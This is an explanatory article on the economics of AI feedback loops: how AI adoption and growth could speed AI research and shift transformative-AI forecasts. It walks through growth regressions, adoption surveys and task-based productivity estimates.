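# How AI-driven economic growth feeds back into research speed and forecasts of transformative AI

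## What is being estimated

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise economic output, and a richer economy can spend more on AI research. AI tools also help people build the next generation of AI tools. These effects form a feedback loop, in which what AI produces becomes an input to further AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economic study of this loop to two earlier works. A 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues worked out when automation by AI could make growth accelerate, and a 2023 framework by Tom Davidson was an early formal model of a rapid AI take-off.

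Suppose that many millions of people gain AI tools at work and the economy then grows faster. A forecaster needs to estimate whether this growth would make transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, arrive earlier, and if so, whether by days or by years. The same amount of extra growth can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where the extra money goes and how AI research responds to it.

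### Output, productivity and timelines

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. A bakery that turns $300,000 of flour and fuel into $1 million of bread adds $700,000 to GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. If the bakers go from 10 loaves an hour to 12, their labour productivity rises 20 per cent. The increase may come from a bigger oven, which economists call capital deepening, or from a better way of running the old ovens with the same staff.

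Only the better method raises total factor productivity (TFP), which the policy institute RAND describes as the growth that remains after accounting for hours and capital. Statisticians calculate it by subtracting the growth in hours and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from output growth. If 60 per cent of income goes to labour and 40 per cent to the owners of capital, and output grows 3 per cent, hours 1 per cent and capital 3 per cent, TFP growth is 3 − 0.6 − 1.2, or 1.2 per cent. Nobody observes TFP directly, so any error in measuring output, hours or capital affects the TFP estimate.

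Research speed, which is progress per calendar year, is easy to confuse with research productivity, which is progress per unit of effort. If a laboratory doubles its staff from 10 to 20 and its yearly improvement rises from 10 to 15 per cent, its speed increases by half, but its productivity falls from 1 to 0.75 percentage points per researcher. Forecast dates depend on speed, which a laboratory can increase by spending more even as productivity falls.

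An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else held constant. If 1 per cent more research spending makes progress 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the spending makes progress about 41 per cent faster.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as a spread of probabilities over many years. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, asks for the date of a "general AI system" able to outperform most people on a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, reports that the median answer was 2062 in 2020, 2042 two years before the draft, and 2032 when it was written. By then, a quarter of forecasters expected the system by 2027. The median moved thirty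 years earlier in about four years, which gives a scale for judging any effect of economic feedback on timelines.

### What counts as transformative AI

The draft agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues takes its basic definition of transformative AI from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, who defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition is too vague to identify the year in which the transition happened, so some authors set a threshold. The draft records one threshold of real output growth of at least 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. The published version, as relayed by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), sets a much lower threshold of total factor productivity (TFP) growth at least three to five times its historical average. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell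 and Korinek, 2023) instead defines AI by its mechanism, as transformative once machines can substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth on their own.

The same scenario can count as transformative under one of these thresholds but not another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. The paper calls the scenario's effects transformative, but that growth rate is only half the 30 per cent threshold.

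If transformative AI is defined by a growth threshold, growth is part of the event being forecast. The argument that faster growth will bring transformative AI sooner is then partly circular. The definition also changes which forces matter. Suppose AI that can do all remote office work arrives in 2032, and firms need six years to reorganise around it before output grows at 30 per cent. The correct forecast would be 2032 for the capability and 2038 for the growth rate. Faster adoption could bring the growth date forward to 2035 without changing the capability date.

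The capability could also arrive long before any growth follows. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving its own algorithms while the broader abilities that matter for economic output lag behind.

### From AI use back to AI research

The argument that wider use speeds up AI progress has several steps: people get access to AI, some of them use it, the use saves time, the saved time becomes extra output, part of the output pays for research, and the research makes AI progress faster. Only a fraction of the effect carries through each step.

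A hypothetical example shows how quickly the effect can shrink. Half of all workers have access to AI tools and two in five of those use them, which makes 20 per cent of the workforce. The tools save each user 5 per cent of working time, or 1 per cent of all hours. Half of the saved time goes into extra work, so output rises 0.5 per cent. AI research keeps its share of national spending, so its funding also rises 0.5 per cent. If the elasticity of progress with respect to funding is 0.5, progress speeds up by 0.25 per cent, and advances that would have taken ten years arrive about nine days early. A real loop repeats, and the true numbers may be far larger, but the multiplication is the same. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop as the product of the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

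That chain is the most indirect route because it passes through the output of the whole economy. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the country devotes a given share of GDP to research, so a GDP 5 per cent higher means a research budget 5 per cent higher. This raises the rate of TFP growth by 5 per cent, from about 1 per cent a year to about 1.05 per cent, or by less if extra research money has diminishing returns.

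AI companies' revenue and funding can feed back into research more directly than GDP growth does. Trammell and Korinek put US GDP in 2024 at $29 trillion. A company whose sales rise from $20 billion to $40 billion adds at most 0.07 per cent to an economy of that size, but it has twice as much revenue to spend on chips and researchers. Investors may also provide the money before the sales appear. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, "output" can mean either GDP or one firm's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the company version of the feedback loop is already under way. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the annual growth of frontier AI companies at roughly three- to fourfold in computing power and four- to fivefold in revenue.

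Direct help with research does not depend on having customers. An AI system that writes experimental code or proposes a better training method improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make the next system more capable. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and expect the larger economic loops to be slower. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a technological feedback loop, in which advances in one field of research make research in other fields more productive, and an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances further research.

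The routes overlap. Sales by AI companies are part of GDP, and those sales pay for the chips that AI research assistants run on. A forecaster who estimated each route's effect separately and added the results would count some of the same money twice.

Growth figures can also change a forecast because they are evidence of how far AI has already come, whereas the routes above concern how fast it will advance from here. If productivity rises sharply in the industries that use AI most, a forecaster may conclude that current systems are more capable, or are spreading faster, than she had thought. She should then expect transformative AI earlier even if research spending does not rise. Confusing this evidence with the effect of growth on research can lead to double counting, because she may already have moved the date in response to a good productivity figure when she moves it again for the figure's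 effect on budgets.

The evidence may also be thin when people most want it. In three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent above its path without AI, but almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. They note that the muted labour-market effects so far are consistent with both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one. Economists also have doubts about GDP as a forecasting measure that are unrelated to timing.

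### A higher level or a faster rate

Most inventions raise an economy's output while people adopt them, and then growth returns to its old pace from a higher base. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, argues that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, has this kind of effect, benefiting many industries without permanently speeding up growth.

A higher level of output and a faster growth rate are hard to tell apart early on. The three illustrative economies below all start with an output of 100. The first grows at 2 per cent a year throughout. The second gets a one-time gain of 5 per cent from AI, spread evenly over the first five years. The third moves to 3 per cent growth and stays there.

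| | No AI effect | One-time 5% gain over five years | Lasting rise to 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 3 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Output after 5 years | 110.4 | 115.9 | 115.9 |
| Growth in year 10 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Output after 10 years | 121.9 | 128.0 | 134.4 |

The two AI economies are identical to the first decimal place for five years. A statistician can tell them apart only when growth in one falls back in year six, and real data are far noisier than this. A forecast extrapolated from the first five years would be right for only one of them.

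According to Planned Obsolescence, the world economy's annual growth rate rose from less than 0.1 per cent in the distant past to about 1 per cent around 1800 and about 3 per cent in recent decades. The post attributes this acceleration to sustained effort at innovation rather than to any single technology. It reports that about 20 million people now work in research and development, and the author guesses that the effort two thousand years ago was a thousand times smaller. AI could therefore change the growth rate for much longer if it greatly enlarged that effort than if it only made offices more efficient.

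### How effort turns into progress

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an idea production function. The version in Cunningham and colleagues comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

progress per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is research effort and A is the level of technology. In a model of the whole economy, A is the stock of useful ideas. In a model of AI alone, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given standard. By one simple measure, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called "effective compute", a common measure of AI progress. λ and β must be estimated separately for each definition of A.

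The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of research progress with respect to research effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5. λ can be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work or must wait for the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of working in parallel, but that this may change if automation makes research effort grow very fast.

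The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder proportional improvement becomes as technology advances. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = L^λ × A^(−β)

With L constant, everything depends on β. The table below starts each case at 10 per cent growth and keeps effort the same throughout.

| Technology level | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
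| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 10% | 3.5% | 1.25% | 0.16% |

At β = 1, the researchers add the same absolute amount to the technology level every year. If the level starts at 1 and they add 0.1 a year, it reaches 2 after ten years, when growth is 5 per cent, and 4 after thirty years, when growth is 2.5 per cent. Growth slows because the same step is a smaller fraction of a larger total. If β were negative, each advance would make the next proportional gain easier.

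If β is positive, research effort must keep rising to hold technological growth steady. With β = 1 and λ = 1, effort must double each time technology doubles. With the same β and λ = 0.5, it must quadruple. Trammell and Korinek show that, in the long run, technology grows at the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/β. They cite an economy-wide estimate of one third for that ratio, which means that a research workforce growing at 3 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 1 per cent a year.

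Trammell and Korinek point out that the usual estimates recover the ratio λ/β but do not show whether both numbers are high or both are low. Researchers have multiplied for a century while growth in the richest economies stayed roughly constant, and there are two possible explanations. Ideas may be getting harder to find, so that β is positive and the extra researchers have only kept pace. Or β and λ may both be close to zero, so that ideas are no harder to find and adding researchers hardly speeds anything up.

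Anyone forecasting the 2030s needs separate estimates of λ and β, because their ratio determines how much a permanent increase in effort eventually raises technology, but not how quickly. Suppose technology has been growing at 1 per cent a year and effort then doubles permanently. With either λ = 1 and β = 3 or λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the ratio is one third and technology eventually rises 26 per cent above its old path. With the high values, the growth rate doubles at once and half of the gain arrives in just under 20 years. With the low values, the growth rate rises by only 7 per cent at first and half of the gain takes well over 200 years to arrive.

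The doubling in that example raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because β gradually brings growth back to its old pace. Korinek and colleagues find the same pattern in a calibrated model. In their extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher in 2030 and research input rises with it. That would eventually put the stock of ideas about 10 per cent above its path without AI, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 per cent above. They call these innovation effects a likely lower bound because new ideas in their model do not improve AI itself. Measured TFP rises more than the stock of ideas because it also includes savings from doing existing tasks with AI, so a jump in TFP does not by itself show that research has sped up.

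The effort in the equation, L, can come from AI as well as people. Higher GDP or company revenue can increase L by paying for more researchers and chips, and AI that does part of the research increases it directly. When L rises with A in this way, progress slows down or keeps accelerating depending on whether the added effort outweighs β.

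## Measuring the spread of AI and its effect on growth

In late 2025, about 18 per cent of US firms used AI, about 41 per cent of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78 per cent of the workforce had an employer that used AI in some form. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), takes these figures from three surveys, each from November or December. An economist relating the spread of AI to growth must choose one of these measures or find another, and the choice can change the growth estimate severalfold.

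### Counting AI users

The 18 per cent comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and received about 20,000 responses per two-week round in late 2025. Each firm counts once, whatever its size, and about 57 per cent of US firms have fewer than five employees, so the figure mostly describes very small businesses. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms, but they employ 56 per cent of workers and adopt AI the most.

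The 78 per cent figure comes from executives who answer the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty, and it weights each firm by its number of employees. If one department of a 10,000-person company uses AI, all 10,000 employees count towards the figure. Allen treats it as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The 41 per cent figure comes from a household survey that asks people about their own use.

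Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weights the Census survey's answers by employment and gets 32 per cent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the rest. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the Atlanta survey gives executives a list that includes text generation, image creation, machine learning for data processing and robotics, and counts a firm that ticks any of them as a user. The Census survey asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. Allen adds that Census respondents may assume the question refers to substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

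A change in the Census Bureau's question on AI use shows how much wording matters. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover use "in any of its business functions". Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which implies that the share had reached just under 10 per cent. Three months later, under the new wording, the share was 18 per cent.

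The pattern across industries suggests that the change in wording caused most of the increase, though some firms did start using AI in those three months. Reported use jumped by 159 per cent in manufacturing but by only 47 per cent in professional services. Manufacturers are likely to use AI in the office long before they use it on the production line. Poleg, a writer who charts the Census series, leaves a visible break at November 2025 so that readers do not mistake the jump for adoption.

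Measured by the new question, AI use has grown modestly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The trade publication TechInformed, reporting on a July working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. According to that working paper, businesses in 2023 expected the share of AI users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI six months later, which was close to the outcome.

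None of these shares measures how much people use AI. In the household survey that Allen cites, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12 per cent had used it every day of the previous week. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Depth of use is even harder to measure, but surveys can ask what AI has replaced. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Spending is a poor measure of use because AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a company with a flat AI bill may be getting far more work out of it.

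Hours and depth of AI use should matter more for growth than whether people use it at all. But economists tend to work with adoption shares, because those are the figures available for many places over many years.

### How a growth regression works

Suppose an economist has the growth rate of 20 countries in each of 15 years, together with the share of people in each country who used some new technology. These 300 observations are panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same units over time. The simplest regression draws a straight line through them:

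growth = a + b × diffusion

If b is 0.1, countries with 10 points more diffusion grew 1 point faster on average. But rich, well-governed and fast-growing countries tend to adopt new technology early, so b would be positive even if the technology did nothing. The usual equation therefore has more terms:

growth(i, t) = b × D(i, t−1) + c × X(i, t) + country(i) + year(t) + error(i, t)

Here i is the country, t is the year and D is diffusion. X stands for controls such as investment, schooling and the size of the labour force. The country term, or "fixed effect", gives each country its own baseline growth rate, so b reflects only changes in diffusion within a country. For example, if Denmark's courts were equally good throughout the period, their quality cannot inflate the estimate. The year term removes the effect of shocks that hit every country at once, such as a world recession.

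The regression uses the previous year's diffusion because this year's boom cannot have caused last year's purchases. This gives only weak protection against reverse causation, since firms that expect a boom buy equipment in advance. A stronger remedy is an instrument, a variable that raises or lowers adoption but has no other connection with growth. Suppose a region with an old cable network has internet use 10 percentage points higher than a similar region without one, because of the network, and grows 0.5 percentage points faster. Dividing 0.5 by 10 gives an effect of 0.05 percentage points of growth for each percentage point of internet use. This estimate is valid only if the old cables affect growth solely through internet use.

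Economists cannot test that condition directly, so they look for signs that it fails. In a placebo test, they look for an effect where there should be none, such as on growth before the technology arrived. In a test of pre-trends, they check whether early and late adopters were already growing at different rates.

The economist must also choose whether to relate growth to the level of diffusion, which implies a lasting rise in the growth rate, or to the change in diffusion, which implies only a one-time gain in output. It is hard to distinguish the two with a panel covering ten or fifteen years, because the technology is still spreading for most of that time.

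### Telephones and the danger of large estimates

In *Telecommunications Infrastructure and Economic Development*, Röller and Waverman (2000) studied telephone lines in 21 rich OECD countries from 1970 to 1990. Earlier research on roads and other public works had given them reason to be cautious about large estimates. In 1989 David Aschauer had estimated returns to public infrastructure in the United States that were, by Röller and Waverman's account, as high as 70 per cent a year. When later researchers gave each US state its own fixed effect or allowed for causation in both directions, the estimated returns fell sharply, in some studies to zero.

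Telephones present the same difficulty, because people buy more of them as they get richer. Röller and Waverman therefore estimated four equations together. In the first, GDP depends on capital, labour and telephone lines. In the second, demand for lines depends on income and price. In the third, investment in telephone networks depends on prices, government deficits and geography, and in the fourth, the growth of the network depends on that investment. They found a strong effect of income on demand, with 1 per cent more income per head going with about 2 per cent more demand for lines.

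Without fixed effects, the model attributed 1.80 percentage points of annual growth to telephones, or 92 per cent of the 1.96 per cent average growth in GDP per head. Röller and Waverman rejected this as excessive. When they gave each country its own baseline, the contribution fell to 0.59 points, about a third of growth. Allowing for two-way causation made less difference. When they dropped the other three equations, which allow for it, the estimates from simpler versions of the model barely changed, though in a more detailed version the effect for countries with many telephones rose by about a quarter.

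Even the smaller estimate gives implausible results for individual countries. It implies that telephones added 3.32 percentage points to annual growth in Sweden, where GDP per head grew by only 2.02 per cent. This happens because Röller and Waverman replaced the number of lines per person, p, with p/(0.7 − p), which rises steeply as p approaches 0.7. Sweden went from 0.46 lines per person to 0.68, an increase of about half, but the transformed figure rose more than twentyfold.

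In the more detailed version, Röller and Waverman tested whether telephones matter more once most people have one. Above 40 lines per 100 people, or roughly one per household, the effect on output was about twice as large as at low penetration. They suggest that network effects may be the reason, since a telephone is more useful the more people it can reach. It is not obvious that AI works this way. A chatbot that drafts a contract is about as useful to its first customer as to its millionth, although shared tools and habits may create weaker network effects.

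### Broadband and the use of old networks

The best-known estimate of the internet's effect on growth comes from *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck and colleagues, 2011), which uses data on OECD countries from 1996 to 2007. It finds that a 10-percentage-point increase in broadband penetration raised annual growth in GDP per head by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

The instrument is the size of the telephone and cable-television networks that countries already had before broadband. Early broadband ran over those copper and coaxial lines, so a country with more of them could connect more homes cheaply. The study assumes that broadband spread along an S-shaped logistic curve:

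penetration(i, t) = ceiling(i) / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here s is the speed of diffusion, m is the midpoint year, and the old networks predict each country's ceiling. Suppose the predicted ceilings for two countries are 30 and 20 subscriptions per 100 people. The countries should differ by 1 subscription per 100 people when the curve is a tenth of the way up, by 5 at the midpoint, and eventually by 10.

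The method depends on this widening gap because the size of an old telephone network is a single number for each country, and fixed effects absorb anything constant within a country. The S-curve turns that number into a prediction that varies from year to year. In effect, the regression tests whether differences in growth followed the same S-shaped path as the predicted differences in broadband.

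One objection is that countries with large telephone networks may be good at adopting technology in general. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, supports this objection by finding that countries rank in much the same order for one technology after another. In a regression on broadband alone, the estimated effect of broadband could easily include the effects of computers and mobile phones. The working paper behind the broadband study, also titled *Broadband infrastructure and economic growth*, reports a placebo test for this problem, in which the old networks predicted the spread of broadband but not of mobile phones or computers. The result also held when the researchers included country and year effects, and when they allowed the old networks to have a linear effect of their own on growth.

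These checks make it more believable that broadband raised growth, but the size of the effect is still hard to believe. At 20 subscriptions per 100 people, the coefficient implies 1.8 to 3 percentage points of extra growth every year, which roughly equals or exceeds the entire growth rate of OECD countries in the telephone study.

How long the extra growth lasts is also uncertain. *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009), a summary from the Ifo Institute in Munich, calculates that if Germany had raised broadband use by 10 points in 2003, its income per head in 2007 would have been 3.7 to 5.9 per cent higher. That is roughly four years of the estimated extra growth, compounded. If the extra growth continued for twenty years, the same 10 points would make Germany 20 to 35 per cent richer, but twelve years of data are too few to show whether it would. The summary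 also reports, more cautiously, that income per head was on average 2.7 to 3.9 per cent higher after countries introduced broadband than before.

### Submarine cables in Africa

Submarine cables brought fast internet to the African coast at different times, and only places connected to the land network could benefit when one arrived. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) compared how employment changed in connected and unconnected places within the same country after a cable arrived, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, if employment rises from 60 to 64 per cent in connected places and from 58 to 59 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect is 4 minus 1, or 3 percentage points.

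An inland town has little control over when a cable reaches the coast, so the timing is a good source of variation. The land network is less random, because companies lay cable to busy towns first. This does not bias the estimates as long as connected and unconnected places would have followed parallel trends without the cable, so the main check on these studies is whether the trends were parallel before it arrived.

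Using three datasets covering 12 countries, Hjort and Poulsen found large increases in employment, including among less educated workers, and higher average incomes. In the countries with data on firms, more firms opened, and productivity and exports rose. They also checked whether jobs had simply moved from unconnected towns to connected ones, because the method would count each such job twice, as a gain in one place and a loss in the other. They found little or no such movement.

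Comparisons within countries avoid many of the problems of comparing countries such as Sweden and Turkey, but they miss anything that affects a whole country equally, such as lower prices or new tax revenue. Those national effects matter when forecasting how much more a country could spend on research.

### Arrival and intensity

Cross-country regressions also need an estimate of how long technologies take to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the list of technologies to 31, covered 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years.

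A technology's arrival in a country is only the start of its diffusion. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline calls relative to economic output in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The curves look roughly like the same curve shifted sideways and up or down. A sideways shift means the technology arrived later, and a downward shift means the country uses it less even after many years.

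Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over the past two centuries poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), estimates both the delay in adoption and the intensity of use for 25 major technologies, and links low intensity to barriers to adoption and to distortions within industries. The World Intellectual Property Organization paper puts the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53 per cent of that in advanced ones.

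AI's arrival lag is close to zero wherever people can open a website, so countries are likely to differ mostly in how intensively they use it. Two countries could both get chatbots in 2023 and have nearly every firm using them by 2030, while the average worker uses AI for ten hours a week in one country and one hour a week in the other. Both countries would score almost the same on an adoption survey.

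Comin and colleagues also found that technologies do not follow a logistic S-curve once the measure includes how intensively adopters use them. This is a limited problem for the broadband study, which counts subscriptions rather than hours online. It is more serious for anyone who fits an S-curve to the share of firms using AI and concludes that the economic effect will level off when the share does, because firms that already count as users may keep finding new uses for decades.

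### Applying the broadband estimate to AI

In the Census survey for November 2025 to January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI and 22 per cent expected to use it within six months. The broadband coefficient is 0.09 to 0.15 points of annual growth per point of diffusion. If it also held for AI, this 4-point rise would add 0.36 to 0.6 points to annual growth, a large gain for the US economy.

The table below applies the same coefficient to other measures of the spread of AI. All the growth figures are illustrative.

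| Measure of AI use | Rise in points | Implied extra annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, from 18% to the expected 22% | 4.0 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| US firms, old Census question, year to September 2025 | 3.9 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| US workers using generative AI at work, year to November 2025 | 9.7 | 0.87 to 1.46 |
| US workers using it daily, same year | 2.9 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| UK firms, early 2025 to the following winter | 10 | 0.90 to 1.50 |
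| US manufacturers, old Census question to new | 7.5 | 0.68 to 1.13 |

The rows for US workers describe the same people in the same year, but one implies more than three times as much growth as the other. The growth implied by the last row is not credible, because most of the rise in that row came from a change in a survey's wording.

The coefficient is for broadband subscriptions per person, which are a different measure from the share of firms using AI. Everyone in a subscribing household can use the connection all day, whereas a firm that reports using AI may have one employee who asked a chatbot a question last week. The broadband estimate also relies on differences that old telephone and cable networks created between rich countries, and nothing comparable determines which American firms use AI. Finally, the growth that such regressions pick up includes domestic construction work and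 equipment sales from laying the network, and a business that opens a chatbot account generates very little of either.

Even successive generations of broadband differ in value. *Go for Gigabit?*, a study of high-speed broadband in the European Union, concludes that public support pays for itself when coverage and adoption are around 50 per cent but would probably produce a net loss at 100 per cent coverage. If a coefficient for basic internet does not reliably apply to fast internet, there is little reason to expect it to apply to AI.

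### What firms report about AI

Direct evidence from firms using AI gives much smaller estimates. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent of executives said it had had no effect on their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average reported gain over the three years was 0.29 per cent, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. In Britain, the share of firms using AI had risen by 10 percentage points in less than a year. Applying the broadband coefficient to that rise alone would imply a gain at least three times as large as the one British executives reported for all three years.

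The average of 0.29 per cent is less precise than it looks. Executives chose among five categories, and the researchers gave each one a value: 7.5 per cent for a large gain, 2.5 per cent for a small gain, zero for no effect, and the corresponding negative values for losses. If the 11 per cent who reported an effect had all chosen "small gain", the average would be 0.275 per cent, so the published figure depends heavily on the value of 2.5. If small gains were about 1 per cent, the average would be closer to 0.1 per cent. The published figure could also be too low, since few executives would notice a rise of 0.3 per cent in sales per employee. If all the firms that reported no effect had gained that much, the true average would be nearly twice the published one.

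The survey relies entirely on executives' own judgement to identify AI's effect. Yotzov and colleagues show that the panels track national output and employment well and that executives' forecasts of their own sales and hiring usually come close to what happens. This is good evidence that the respondents know their businesses. But judging AI's effect requires estimating what sales would have been without AI, which, unlike last year's sales, nobody can look up.

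The same executives expect much larger gains over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4 per cent on average and by about 2.3 per cent in the United States. They also expect to employ 0.7 per cent fewer people, so output would rise by only about 0.8 per cent. Higher output pays for more research, so a forecaster who used the productivity figure instead of the output figure would overstate this part of the feedback by about three quarters. During 2025, British executives raised their forecast of the productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent.

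*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, is more positive. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, and the study finds gains in labour productivity, with the largest effects in finance and high-skill services. It attributes the gains mainly to higher revenue-based total factor productivity rather than to more capital per worker. This measure rises when a firm makes more with the same inputs, but also when it charges higher prices. A bank that uses AI to design a more profitable credit card may look more productive even if the economy produces nothing extra. Adding up such gains across firms can therefore overstate their contribution to GDP.

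Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't has the same problem as comparing countries in the telephone study. Using British company accounts, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms with higher labour productivity, more employees and higher wages were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. AI may have caused some of that growth, but well-run firms tend both to grow faster and to try new tools. A useful pre-trend test would compare the same firms' productivity growth before 2022. If the future adopters' productivity was already growing half a percentage point a year faster, researchers should subtract that half point from any estimate of AI's effect on annual growth.

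Sudden events help avoid this selection problem because firms do not choose when they happen. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of share prices by Andrea Eisfeldt and co-authors, which found that firms whose workers' jobs were highly exposed to AI gained 5 per cent in value relative to others in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release surprised investors, so the timing is convincing evidence that it caused the gain. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and those could come from lower wage bills or from customers taken from rivals as well as from higher output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whom Yotzov and colleagues also cite, studied outcomes in Danish workplaces and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024.

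Publication bias could distort the evidence, because researchers and journals find a large effect more interesting than none. A common check is to plot many estimates against their precision. Without bias, imprecise estimates should scatter on both sides of the precise ones, so a shortage of low or negative results among them suggests that some were never published. This check needs many comparable estimates, but studies of AI in firms define AI use and productivity differently. Yotzov and colleagues note that estimates of adoption alone differ by more than a factor of ten. Experiments on time saved at work have a related weakness, because researchers tend to run them on tasks where AI is likely to help. The first large estimates of AI's effect also call for caution, because early estimates in the infrastructure studies shrank when other researchers applied stricter methods.

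Italy provided a natural experiment in the opposite direction. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Italian firms had not chosen to give it up, so a researcher can compare their output with that of similar firms elsewhere in Europe before, during and after the ban. As placebo tests, the researcher can look for a drop in Italian work that made no use of ChatGPT, and can repeat the analysis as if the ban had begun a month earlier. Italians could get round the block by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country, so the comparison would tend to understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few firms had reorganised any work around it. Even an accurate estimate would measure the short-term disruption to early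 users, which could be much smaller or larger than the effect of AI on growth over several years.

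## Estimating growth from time saved on tasks

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on growth from the time it saves on particular tasks. The basic calculation multiplies three numbers: the share of work in the economy that AI could help with, the share of that work that firms move to AI, and the percentage by which the move cuts its cost. If these are 20, 25 and 10 per cent, the saving is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent of all costs, so the economy can produce about 0.5 per cent more with the same people and machines.

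*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* reports predictions ranging from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year, depending on the model and its assumptions. The task calculation has so few inputs that one can usually find which of them causes a disagreement.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the result behind this multiplication in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the size of that improvement multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. For many tasks at once, the formula is

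TFP growth ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where s is a task's cost as a share of GDP and g is the proportional fall in that cost. If proofreading makes up 0.5 per cent of GDP and AI makes it 20 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 per cent.

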